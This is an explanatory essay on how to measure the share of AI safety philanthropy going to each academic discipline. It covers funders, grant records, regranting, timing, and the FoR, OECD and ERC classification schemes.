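# Measuring the disciplinary composition of AI safety grant portfolios

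## What a tally by discipline counts

AI safety is the research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Foundations and private donors fund a good part of it, with hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and probably well over a billion in 2026. People who follow the field often claim that this money favours machine learning, or governance, at the expense of philosophy and other subjects. A tally by discipline can test that claim. To make one, a researcher assigns each grant in a portfolio (all the grants that one funder, or a stated group of funders, made in a stated period) to an academic discipline such as computer science, law or philosophy, then calculates each discipline's share of the money.

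The arithmetic is easy. The assigning is harder, because funders don't sort their grants that way and because "discipline" has more than one meaning.

### The funders

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder. It was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, when it also turned its programme areas into funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money still comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. (Field-building is spending on training, fellowships, events and infrastructure, as opposed to research projects.) In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly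 more than in all of 2025.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs rounds in which outside evaluators recommend grants and wealthy donors pay for them. Jaan Tallinn was the only donor until Moskovitz joined him in 2026. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in small grants, many to individuals. From 2017 on, it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, before its managers closed it in August 2026. The post *Closing the LTFF* explains that they had other work they thought more valuable, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has taken over much of its scope. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives less than its public profile might suggest, at least on the list it publishes, but its *2025 Grants* page says it covers only some of that year's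 awards.

Several funders are new, or new at this scale. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, but it had not published a list of them by November. Astralis pools donors' money for work in Europe and Asia. Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, runs funding rounds modelled on SFF's. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making many grants this year, and the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years through the GTR AI Safety Fund.

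Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a small grantmaking platform, gives these figures as of 1 November 2026:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | 232 | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | not given | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | 88 | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | not given | $100M |
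| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | not given | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | 27 | $20M |
| Future of Life Institute | $7.08M | 8 | not given |
| Manifund | $6M | 144 | $8M |
| LTFF, then Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | 20 | $4M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | none | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | not given | $100M |
| Lightcone Commons | none | none | $45M |
| BlueDot Impact | negligible | negligible | $11M |
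| GTR AI Safety Fund | not given | not given | about $10M |

The 2025 column adds up to roughly $573 million, though many of the figures are estimates and some money appears in two rows because funders also give to one another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71 percent of that total, so a tally of AI safety philanthropy in 2025 mostly reflects one organisation's choices.

Even Coefficient Giving's total depends on which grants are included. The $409 million is the sum of two public lists, one for its AI fund ($324.3 million) and one for a fund covering global catastrophic risks more broadly ($85.0 million). The organisation's own figure of $351 million is for technical safety, security and field-building, a heading that does not mention governance. If that figure excludes governance grants, a tally based on it would miss much of the portfolio's law and political science.

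### What a grant record contains

A tally by discipline usually has little information to draw on. Open Philanthropy's public list had five fields: grant title, organisation, focus area, amount and date. Each entry also had a page with a sentence or two of description. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the organisation, the amount, the charity that receives the money and a purpose. The purpose is nearly always "General support", meaning that the grantee may spend the money on any of its work. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's entry lists $1,607,000 for "General support".

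Other funders publish more. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024), which funds research on how AI systems can cooperate, lists each grant's researcher, university, amount and years, with a summary of the project. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also publishes short summaries, but a summary doesn't always show which discipline a grant supports. FLI's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records $1.95 million of general support for a body whose mission is to shape policy, promote research and build a community, which could involve several disciplines or none in particular.

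None of these records has a field for academic discipline. Whoever wants one has to infer it.

### Discipline, research agenda and cause area

Funders do supply two other kinds of label, and most of the confusion in arguments about who gets the money comes from mistaking these labels for disciplines.

A research agenda is a line of work within AI safety, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. In a typical case, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research* describes $1,095,017 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting language models. An earlier award, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, provided $116,072 for a postdoctoral post in the same lab. Here the agenda falls within one discipline, computer science, so a coder who knows the agenda can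 infer the discipline with little risk of error.

The shortcut fails for "AI governance", which is also an agenda. Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance* ($1,536,222, May 2017) funded a fellowship, research and meetings on governance and policy at a law school. Good Ventures lists $19,783 for a professor's "legal research on AI governance", which identifies both the discipline and the agenda. Good Ventures' *Hebrew University of Jerusalem — Governance of AI Lab* is nearly as clear, with $2,725,000 for work on AI governance and "legal alignment". But the description of Open Philanthropy's *San José State University AI Research* gives only a professor's name, the sum of $39,000 and the topics, forecasting and governance, so the discipline could be philosophy, economics, political science or something else. Coefficient Giving's call for governance projects, which an effective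 altruism opportunities board listed as *Request for Proposals*, invited technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis under a single heading.

A cause area, the funder's heading for the problem a grant addresses, is wider still. Under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", Open Philanthropy filed grants for research on computational complexity theory at a Texas university, zero-knowledge proofs (a cryptographic technique) in Illinois ($615,000), an initiative on chip export controls ($240,597) and training bootcamps ($140,382). A mathematician, a cryptographer, a specialist in international relations and a teacher might have done this work. Open Philanthropy filed a separate $885,000 grant for "AI Safety Research" at the same Texas university under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

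Headings can also change while the work stays the same. The Packard Foundation's record *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. The 2025 grant falls under "Special Initiatives" and the 2026 grant under "Just Societies, Democracy, Rights, and Governance". A tally that treated these headings as disciplines would show the dialogues moving from no particular field into political theory.

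If 60 percent of the money goes to technical work, the share that goes to computer science could be higher or lower, because technical work includes mathematics and governance includes some computer science.

### Three meanings of discipline

Suppose a researcher with a doctorate in philosophy uses a grant to run experiments on whether language models hold stable preferences, and publishes the result at a machine learning conference. If a tally classifies grants by the researcher's training, this is a philosophy grant. If it classifies them by method, it's probably not, since the work consists of experiments on software. It's also not a philosophy grant if the tally goes by readership, because the people who will read and cite the paper are computer scientists.

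A tally by discipline can reasonably classify grants by method, by the grantee's training, or by who reads the results, and each approach uses different evidence. A good grant description covers what the grantee will do, so coding from descriptions mostly measures method. The grantee's department or degree is imperfect evidence of training, because people change fields and many grantees work at nonprofits without departments. The journal or conference where the results appear is evidence of who reads them.

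Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. By the researchers' training, this is clearly a mathematics grant. Its discipline by method depends on whether the mathematicians prove theorems or end up training models, and its discipline by readership depends on where they publish, so the three classifications could differ widely. Some subjects belong to several disciplines even by method alone. For example, the Cooperative AI Foundation gave $500,000 for a lab at Carnegie Mellon University that works on the foundations of decision theory and game theory, which economists, philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists all regard as partly theirs.

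The claim being tested should determine which meaning of "discipline" a tally uses. "Philosophers can't get funded" is a claim about training. "Nobody pays for philosophical analysis of AI risk" is about method, and a funder could refute it with grants to computer scientists who do conceptual work. "Philosophy as a discipline ignores the subject" is closest to a claim about readership. If a tally from descriptions put philosophy at 5 percent and a tally from degrees put it at 12 percent (both figures are invented), both could be correct.

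A good part of the money has no discipline under any of the three meanings. FLI's published 2025 grants include support for a journalism project, a faith-based initiative in Utah and digital content from a film and television company. Assigning these to academic fields would only add noise, so a tally needs a non-disciplinary category and has to report the total for that category.

### Why anyone counts

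Government research agencies have long tallied their grants by discipline, mainly because politicians ask. In *Machine-learning based classification of research grant award records*, Freyman, Byrnes and Alexander note that policy makers frequently want to know how much an agency spends on particular fields or topics, and that agencies sort their budgets by discipline, programme area or socio-economic objective, meaning the social purpose the research serves. They classified US National Science Foundation grants by discipline and, separately, by objective. A foundation's cause area is similar to an objective in that it describes what the money is for, whereas a count by discipline shows what kind of scholarship the money funds.

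Private foundations don't face the same questions from legislatures, but they can still use a count by discipline. Coefficient Giving chooses its causes by importance, tractability (how much funding can contribute to progress) and neglectedness, which it measures by the philanthropic money a cause already attracts. The same test works for disciplines within a cause. A donor who thinks AI safety needs more legal scholarship would want to know whether law already receives $2 million a year or $40 million. The same number is useful to university departments deciding whether to hire and to students deciding what to study.

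A tally by discipline could also inform how funders look for projects. The post *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* argues that a fund open to applications from anyone finds projects that nobody would have thought to ask for. Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly seek out their own grantees. A tally could check whether open funds reach more disciplines.

A discipline's low share is a weak argument by itself for funding it more, because neglectedness is one of three criteria. The discipline may receive little because it has little to offer on the problem or because few of its members have applied, and the tally can't distinguish these reasons.

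### Dollars, effort and impact

Money is the easiest thing to count, but it measures research effort poorly. Coefficient Giving has encouraged its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for higher salaries to compete for talent. Both raise the cost of a year of machine learning research, while philosophy needs little computing. Suppose, hypothetically, that a researcher in either field costs $150,000 a year and that the machine learning researcher uses another $150,000 in computing. If each field receives a $3 million grant, the money funds ten researcher-years of machine learning and twenty of philosophy, so philosophy gets half the dollars but two thirds of the researcher-years. Real salaries would also differ between the fields, which would widen the gap if machine learning pays more.

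Counting grants instead of dollars doesn't fix this, because grants vary too much in size. By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth a total of $9.15 million, according to Manifund, while a single Coefficient Giving grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, was worth $160 million. BlueDot's grants would count 1,276 times as much as Resolution's if a discipline's share were measured by number of grants, but Resolution's would count more than seventeen times as much as all of BlueDot's if it were measured in dollars. It is better to report both shares, and what they would be without the largest grant.

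Timing also distorts the tally. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, received a three-year, $68 million renewal, and a tally by award date counts the whole sum in the first year.

A discipline with a small share of philanthropic money may have other sources of funding. The US National Science Foundation gave Northeastern University $9 million for research into how large language models operate, about eight times the two-year philanthropic grant to Bau's research there. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, and a law professor on a university salary may write about AI liability without a grant.

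A tally by discipline is even further from measuring impact. Coefficient Giving calls its dollar figures a "proxy" and says its actual goal is progress on the problems it addresses. For causes whose outcomes are very hard to measure, such as catastrophic risk, it relies more on judgement and ranking than on formal cost-effectiveness estimates. Nobody can weight a tally by impact, because there is no agreed number for how much good each grant did.

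### The steps of the job

An analyst first chooses the funders and years, collects the grants, and removes duplicates created when one funder passed money to another. The analyst then chooses the disciplines and writes a codebook, which lists the categories and the rules for assigning grants to them, including projects that span several fields. The analyst codes each grant from its description, the grantee's department and training, or the papers it produced, and a second person independently codes a sample to see how often the two agree. Finally, the analyst computes each discipline's share of the dollars and of the number of grants, with a range for the uncertainty, and states which meaning of discipline these shares measure.

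## Assembling the list of grants

A discipline's share is a fraction whose denominator comes from the list of grants. If an analyst leaves out some grants or enters others twice, the shares change, however accurately the grants are coded.

### Where AI safety stops

The easiest way to assemble the list is to take only the grants a funder files under "AI", but funders don't choose their headings for this purpose. Under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", Open Philanthropy listed $18,548 to SecureBio for a dashboard of AI's biological capabilities and $2,320,000 to Global Shield for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. It filed a grant of about $1 million to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains machine learning engineers for alignment work, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". Restricting the tally to the AI heading would therefore add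 a little biology and leave out some computer science.

Other funders' headings cause different problems. The OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's impact on young people, according to Manifund, so including it could add biologists and psychologists to the count. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, has a Digital Minds Fund as well as a Frontier AI Fund. An analyst who counted only the Frontier AI Fund's grants would probably miss most of Longview's grants for philosophy of mind.

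Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, starts from a definition instead. It covers research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, ethics, disinformation and the labour market. That removes most labour economics and media studies, and a good part of sociology, privacy law and applied ethics. Within philosophy, it excludes the work of many ethicists but not that of decision theorists, so a low share for philosophy could just mean that philosophers work on the excluded topics.

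Using this definition, McAleese counted $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy accounted for $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) for $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $10 million and a one-off OpenAI grant programme for $9.9 million. Smaller sources made up the rest. The definition substantially reduced some of these figures. For example, it excluded about a third of the $19.86 million that SFF gave that year.

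One reader of the overview wanted an even narrower boundary. They saw AI safety as a particular branch of research and development, and thought governance research, cryptography and activism belonged under a broader name such as "AI risk mitigation". Counting grants this way would exclude most of the law and political science, so computer science's share would jump even though the funders had made the same grants.

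A definition also leaves borderline cases to judgement. McAleese tried to estimate how much universities spend on AI safety from sources outside effective altruism, the movement that many of these funders grew out of. His estimates range from $220,000 to $64 million a year, depending mostly on whether general academic work on topics such as robustness and transparency counts. He settled on about $1 million. Nearly all of the disputed work is computer science, so if an analyst includes university spending, this choice could greatly change that discipline's share.

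A broad definition brings ethics, fairness and labour back in, along with the foundations that fund them. Humanity AI, a pooled fund of ten foundations, has committed $500 million over five years. If it spends evenly, that comes to $100 million a year, nearly as much as McAleese's total for 2024. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026), a post on a commercial grants blog, breaks down the first $18.1 million: $500,000 each to twelve organisations, $3 million to the research institute Data & Society, and $10 million set aside for an open call. These parts add up to $19 million, so at least one figure is wrong. The $10 million has no recipients yet, so only about $9 million can be coded.

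The broad definition leaves out few disciplines, but computer science's share may fall simply because more grants are counted. It also requires searching beyond the usual databases, which concentrate on funders close to effective altruism and so miss much of the social science.

It's better to use several definitions of an AI safety grant than to settle on one. The analyst can mark each grant with the definitions it meets, then publish the disciplines' shares under each definition.

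### Where the records are

Funders' databases are usually the best source, but their detail varies. EA Funds, which housed the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), lists the fund, a project summary, the grantee and the payout for each public grant. It used to publish longer reports in which fund managers explained their grants, but these took a lot of time to write. Coders therefore have more information about some of the older grants.

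Even a good database has missing values. Open Philanthropy's list gives no amount for the complexity theory grant at the University of Texas and no organisation for $20,000 in hackathon prizes. If an analyst treats a blank amount as zero, the Texas grant counts towards its discipline's share of grants but not its share of dollars.

Tax filings can fill some of the gaps. US foundations and charities report their grants on versions of Form 990, which helps with funders such as the Future of Life Institute, whose website is incomplete. The filings come out long after the grants and usually describe a grant's purpose in a few words.

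Several volunteers and small organisations have combined these records. Vipul Naik began the Donations List Website in 2017 to track gifts by foundations and individuals, mostly people in effective altruism and related circles. Rice, a contributor to the site, acknowledges in the introduction *Donations List Website* that contributors updated the data on a "somewhat arbitrary" schedule and assigned cause areas ad hoc, sometimes using different phrases for the same cause. A search of the site for "AI safety" will find only the grants whose tags contain that phrase.

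The most comprehensive list is now Trace, which Manifund built after finding the existing lists too patchy. *Announcing Trace* reports that, as of August 2026, Trace tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding since 2003, in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders to over 1,800 recipients. Automated programs collect most of the data from about two dozen sources, including funders' websites, an archived copy of a defunct fund's site, Form 990s, the Donations List Website and disclosures by recipients. Anyone can download the data as a spreadsheet.

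Trace is a sensible place to start, but its rows need checking and filtering before anyone codes them. Manifund warns that AI assigned most of the cause tags and that some may be wrong. Where a funder doesn't report its donations, Manifund enters an estimated total and labels it as such. An analyst should remove these estimates from the list and report them separately, since they have no recipient or project to code. Trace also includes many animal welfare grants, which came with the data from Coefficient Giving and EA Funds. Naik asked Manifund to caution users that the data from his site is preliminary and not fully vetted.

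The guesses can be quite inaccurate. In the summer of 2026, Manifund estimated for its funder bulletin that Longview would give about $350 million that year. It got this figure by doubling the rise in a running total on Longview's website between January and June. By November it expected $200 million.

Combining lists also introduces errors. *EA Grants Database* announced another combined list, and a reader noticed that its smallest grants all looked like mistakes in reading the source files. The developer then corrected them. Sorting a list by amount and checking the largest and smallest grants takes a few minutes and catches this kind of error. After that, it makes sense to check Coefficient Giving's grants by hand, since they make up most of the money.

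### Money that passes through several hands

Funders often give to other funders, which then make the final grants. This practice, called regranting, can put the same dollar in a list twice. Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF $3.1 million in 2023, and the LTFF made $6.67 million in grants that year. If an analyst adds the transfer to the LTFF's grants, the total is $9.77 million, although the final recipients received only $6.67 million.

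To avoid double counting, McAleese removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total and kept the grants that the LTFF made. This is also the right choice for a tally by discipline, because the grants the LTFF made can usually be assigned to a discipline, unlike a transfer between funders.

Deleting transfers between funders is less suitable when the portfolio belongs to a single funder, because it omits some of what that funder's money supported. To measure Open Philanthropy's portfolio, the analyst could instead credit it with a proportional part of every Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) grant. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40 percent of the LTFF's money in 2022, so it would be credited with about $10,000 of a $25,000 grant from that year. That amount would be classified by the discipline of the project the LTFF funded.

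Some overlaps are easy to miss. The NSF planned to spend $20 million on AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. McAleese's total for 2024 includes a full $10 million from the NSF, so it may count some of Open Philanthropy's money twice. Longview moves most of its money by recommending grants to donors, who may report the same grants as their own. The Donations List Website records donations separately from the money that advisers claim to have influenced.

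Other entries look like duplicates because they name the same research group, but they are separate grants, and deleting one would be a mistake. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $775,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for the InterACT Lab, and $59,400 for the same lab to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers.

The organisation that receives a payment may also differ from the one that does the work. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave Conjecture, an AI company, $245,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers. A coder who looked only at the payee would classify the company instead of the training programme.

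Regranting also makes grants harder to count. Manifund gives budgets to individuals, known as regrantors, who choose projects independently. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, four regrantors together gave $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. An analyst could count that as one grant or four. Either rule is defensible for the count share, as long as the analyst applies it throughout. Timaeus later merged into Resolution, so the list also needs to link an organisation's old and new names.

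### Which year, and which amount

In 2021 Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A tally by award year puts the full amount in the year of the award, as it does with Epoch AI's renewal. A tally by spending year would put $2.2 million in each of five years if the center spends the money evenly. McAleese points to grants like this one to explain why Open Philanthropy's totals vary so much from year to year.

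Counting multi-year grants by award year can distort the figures for a small discipline even more. In 2019 Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Counted this way, policy research funding would be very high in 2019 and then appear to collapse, although the centre kept working throughout.

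Grants should be grouped by award year to support a claim about what funders chose, and by spending year to support a claim about how much research the money supported. Grouping by spending year requires knowing each grant's duration. Some foundations publish durations. For example, an entry in Carnegie Corporation's *Grants Database* gives 24 months for a teacher training project. Open Philanthropy's list had no duration column, although the descriptions sometimes mention a duration. Where the duration is unknown, an analyst can pool several years of awards, which smooths out most of the spikes in the yearly totals.

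The amount of a grant can also be uncertain, because a funder may announce, recommend, commit and pay different sums. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the LTFF, reported recommending $13.0 million and paying out $12.16 million in a period ending in April 2023, but a gap of 6 percent will rarely change a conclusion.

The difference between pledged and disbursed money is much larger for the FTX Future Fund. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX backed the fund, which opened in February 2022 and closed that November when FTX went bankrupt. The fund pledged about $160 million at its launch but disbursed only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants. These figures aren't directly comparable because the fund also supported other causes, but a tally that used the pledge would clearly count money that AI safety never received.

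Even the amount paid can be uncertain. McAleese estimated that the fund gave AI safety projects about $32 million between February and the start of August 2022. He left out later grants because many had to go back to the bankrupt estate, and he warned that the figure could still be too high if the fund hadn't fulfilled all its earlier promises. An analyst should use payments where records exist, subtract any money grantees returned, and keep pledges in a separate column.

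### Grants that don't appear

No list is complete, because funders keep some grants private. In the same LTFF report, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report their grants publicly. They had received $1.41 million, or 11.6 percent of the money paid. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving knows its equivalent figure. People who work in or near government may have more reason to ask for privacy than people who train models. If so, the public list would understate the share of political science, but this is only a guess.

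An analyst can still calculate how much the hidden grants could change a discipline's share. Let *c* be the fraction of the money that is visible, and *s* the discipline's share of the visible money. Its true share lies between *c* × *s*, if it received none of the hidden money, and *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*), if it received all of it. For the LTFF, *c* is 0.884, so a hypothetical discipline with 5 percent of the visible money would have a true share between 4.4 and 16 percent. The upper end is unlikely, but a small discipline's share is less certain than the visible grants suggest.

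Other grants are published, but late. Coefficient Giving normally publishes a grant after paying it, according to its page for grantees, *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*. Open Philanthropy withheld one of its 2021 grants from publication until a second payment due a year later. Any list will therefore undercount grants from the most recent months.

Lists also change after the year ends. In its summer 2026 bulletin, Manifund counted 226 Coefficient Giving grants for 2025 and 234 of its own. By November, the figures were 232 for Coefficient Giving and 144 for Manifund. Grants published late could explain the small rise for Coefficient Giving, but Manifund had probably changed what it counted as its own grants. Anyone who publishes a tally should save a dated copy of the list so that others can reproduce the result.

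### One funder, two totals

In July 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong published a genealogy of AI safety, tracing how its research agendas appeared, merged and faded. Its dataset contains 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations. Each row lists the year, actor, research agenda, type of event, amount (if any), source and the writer's confidence in it.

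The writer counted money in four ways and kept the results apart:

| Way of counting | What it includes | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Itemised grants | A specific sum from a funder in a specific year | $763.6M in 79 entries |
| Donors' annual totals | Everything a funder gave in a year, without separate grants | Open Philanthropy about $304.5M, LTFF about $3.64M |
| Venture capital | Investments in safety companies, which investors expect to earn a return | $268.5M in five rounds |
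| Pledges, budgets and estimates | Promises, organisations' yearly budgets and guesses about the whole field | Not added up, because they overlap |

Open Philanthropy appears in the dataset with $176.77 million in itemised grants and about $304.5 million in annual totals. Both figures can be right, because the annual totals, which run through 2024, include grants that the writer never entered individually. The scope may also differ, because the annual series uses a heading for technical work in the years that have one. Adding the two figures would count many grants twice.

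Only itemised grants can be coded by discipline, and here they add up to 58 percent of the annual totals. If all of them fall within those totals, the formula for hidden grants applies again, and a discipline with 5 percent of the itemised money could have between 3 and 45 percent of all the money. The missing grants are public in this case, so an analyst could add them from Open Philanthropy's list.

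More than half of the "itemised" $763.6 million also seems to consist of totals rather than individual grants. Four of the largest amounts are programme budgets that the British, Canadian and Australian governments announced, which come to about $255 million at the writer's exchange rates. SFF's $144 million matches the sum of its totals for 2020 to 2025, so those entries seem to be whole years of giving. None of this money can be coded until someone finds the individual grants. The dataset also names recipients only in its free text, which makes coding by department slow.

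These choices can change a funder's total severalfold. For Open Philanthropy's spending in 2024, the genealogy lists about $28 million for technical safety, based on the grants database, and also cites the organisation's own figure of about $50 million. McAleese reports $63.6 million for AI safety, and Coefficient Giving now reports $168 million. The last figure covers a broader category and counts commitments, and McAleese calculated his in January 2025, when Open Philanthropy had probably not published all of its 2024 grants. Replacing $63.6 million with $168 million in McAleese's overview would raise the 2024 total from $111.2 million to $215.6 million, and Open Philanthropy's share from 57 to 78 percent.

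### What each row needs

An analyst can avoid most of these problems by recording more about each grant than funders usually publish in one place. Unknown fields should be left blank rather than guessed, so that later users can see what is missing.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A permanent number for the row, with the numbers of any other rows that record the same money |
| Funders | The original donor and, if there was regranting, the funder that made the final grant |
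| Recipients | The organisation that received the payment and the people or programme doing the work, such as Conjecture and SERI MATS |
| Amount | The sum in its original currency and in dollars: £845,790 and $1,037,061 for ARENA |
| Status | Whether the amount is a pledge, a recommendation, a commitment, a payment or an estimate, and whether the grantee returned any of it |
| Dates | The award date, the start date and the duration |
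| Funder's heading | The cause area or programme, in the funder's own words |
| Description | The full text, including any reasons the funder gave |
| Type of support | Research project, field-building or general support |
| Boundary | Each definition of AI safety that the grant meets |
| Source | Where the record came from and the date the analyst copied it |

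## Choosing the disciplines and writing the coding rules

After listing the grants, an analyst has to decide which disciplines to sort them into. Statistical agencies and research funders have already divided research into disciplines, and using one of their schemes instead of inventing a new one lets the analyst compare the results with theirs.

### Three ready-made schemes

The most detailed scheme is the Fields of Research (FoR) codes, which government agencies in Australia and New Zealand use for research statistics. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australian and New Zealand Standard Research Classification, 2020* (2020), the codes divide research into 23 two-digit divisions, which are split into four-digit groups and then six-digit fields. Adversarial machine learning (461101), for example, is a field within the machine learning group (4611), which belongs to the information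 and computing sciences division (46). Coders first pick the division where the largest part of the work takes place, then a group within it, then a field. Each group belongs to the division whose methods it shares, even if its results mostly help another division, so machine learning research meant for regulators stays in machine learning.

This makes FoR a fairly good but imperfect match for a tally by method, since the Bureau also allows for "common knowledge domains". James Cook University's *Fields of Research (FoR)*, a guide to the codes, describes them as categories of methodology but also as the usual answer to "What are you researching?" These descriptions conflict for AI safety, where nearly every grantee could answer "AI" whatever their method. The University of Southern Queensland's *4602. Artificial intelligence*, a list of research outputs under the AI code, includes an article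 about chatbots from the *Alternative Law Journal*. The article may also carry a law code, but a tally that used only the AI code would count legal scholarship as computer science.

The OECD's scheme is much coarser. The UN Statistics Division's *Fields of Research and Development classification (FORD)* describes six broad fields and 42 narrower ones, which group research mainly by subject matter. The scheme has no topic index, so coders have to rely on the short field descriptions in the OECD's *Revised Field of Science and Technology (FOS) Classification in the Frascati Manual* (2007), which uses the scheme's earlier name. Computer science (1.2) excludes hardware, which goes to electrical engineering (2.2), and the social aspects of information, which go to media and communications (5.8).

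Field 6.3 covers philosophy, ethics and religion, but excludes the ethics of specific subfields. Medical ethics, for instance, falls under health sciences. By analogy, AI ethics could fall under computer science, and a foundation could then fund dozens of moral philosophers working on AI ethics without raising philosophy's share.

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds academic research across Europe, sorts applications into 28 panels of reviewers, according to its *Panel members*. The panels are meant to match applications with suitable judges, so they come closer to measuring readership than the other schemes do. The ERC's *Primary panel structure* for 2024 groups political science, international relations and law in one panel (SH2) and philosophy with literature in another (SH5). The ERC was still using these panels in July 2026 (ERC, 2026).

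The member search of the Association of ERC Grantees still uses an older edition of the panels, which splits philosophy across three of them: political philosophy in SH2, philosophy of mind alongside psychology in SH4, and ethics in SH5. A grant on whether AI systems could be conscious would therefore have moved from the psychology panel to the literature panel in 2024. UKRO's *ERC Panel Changes for Upcoming 2024 Calls* notes that "law and economics" also moved, from the economics panel to SH2. Anyone who uses the panels should record which edition they used.

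Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, has its own subject codes, which would be more useful for comparing AI safety funders with other foundations than with research agencies.

The three research schemes place the main subjects in AI safety as follows:

| Subject | FoR | OECD | ERC (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 4611, with other AI in 4602 | 1.2 Computer and information sciences | PE6 Computer science |
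| AI policy | 4407 Policy and administration, 4408 Political science, or 48 Law | 5.6 Political science or 5.5 Law | SH2 Institutions, governance and legal systems |
| Philosophy | 5003, with applied ethics in 5001 | 6.3 Philosophy, ethics and religion | SH5 Texts and concepts |
| Computer security | 4604 | 1.2, or 2.2 for hardware | PE6 |

"Security" in a grant title needs care in all three schemes. It can mean protecting a model's files from theft, which is computer science, or relations between states, which is political science.

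### What a standard scheme gains and loses

The main benefit of using an official classification is that AI safety grants can be compared with other research. The Australian Research Council's *ANZSRC review outcomes paper* explains that the Australian and New Zealand classification lets users compare research across government, business, universities and private nonprofits. An analyst who codes AI safety grants with it could check whether philosophy gets a smaller share of them than of publicly funded research. The comparison should include only research grants, because official research statistics don't cover training camps or campaigns.

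A standard scheme also makes it easier to connect a tally of grants with a tally of papers. OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly work, has matched its subfields to 38 of the OECD's 42 narrower fields, though the OECD hasn't endorsed the result. A human expert and ChatGPT each did the matching, and they differed on only 11 of more than 250 assignments. After consulting researchers in the fields concerned, the project preferred ChatGPT's answer in seven of those cases. An analyst should double-check any similar matching in the same way, since it takes little effort.

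The main drawback of using a standard scheme is the loss of detail, especially in computer science, where most of the money probably is. Under the OECD scheme, grants for interpretability, cryptography and complexity theory would all go into field 1.2. A donor told that 70 percent of the money went to computer science (an invented figure) would learn almost nothing about what it funded. FoR separates machine learning from cybersecurity (4604) and theory of computation (4613), but most technical safety work would still be coded as machine learning, because the computing division has no field for interpretability or alignment.

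Using all six digits doesn't help much. Research on how a language model works could go under deep learning, neural networks or natural language processing, and readers would learn little about the project from the choice. *Recategorising research* (2022), a paper on the codes in the research database Dimensions, gives another reason to stop at four digits. The software behind Dimensions could classify research reliably only to four digits, even though it had about 60,000 grants to learn from that Australian funders had coded by hand to six.

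Standard schemes also group disciplines differently. The ERC reviews law with political science. The Australian Research Council's *Classification codes RFCD SEO and ANZSIC codes* shows that in 2020 the council generally sent law applications to the same panel as philosophy, and political science applications to a different one. The humanities' share of AI safety money could therefore depend on whether law is counted as one of them. It's safer to publish figures for the narrower disciplines and let readers combine them.

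### Two labels for each grant

Recording each grant's discipline and research agenda in separate columns keeps most of the detail that would otherwise be lost. The Australian and New Zealand classification is similar, with one set of codes for the field of research and another for the research's socio-economic objective. For AI safety, the agenda replaces the objective. David Bau's grant at Northeastern University would be coded "computer science" and "interpretability", and the UCLA School of Law grant would be coded "law" and "AI governance".

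An analyst needs both columns to count how much governance money goes to lawyers and how much to computer scientists. The agenda column can also change as the field changes, while the disciplines stay fixed so that they can be compared from year to year.

A reasonable set of disciplines is computer science, mathematics and statistics, engineering, law, political science and public policy, economics, philosophy, psychology, biology, and "other discipline". Each should have its FoR and OECD codes written beside it. Machine learning, security and theory are worth keeping as subcategories of computer science.

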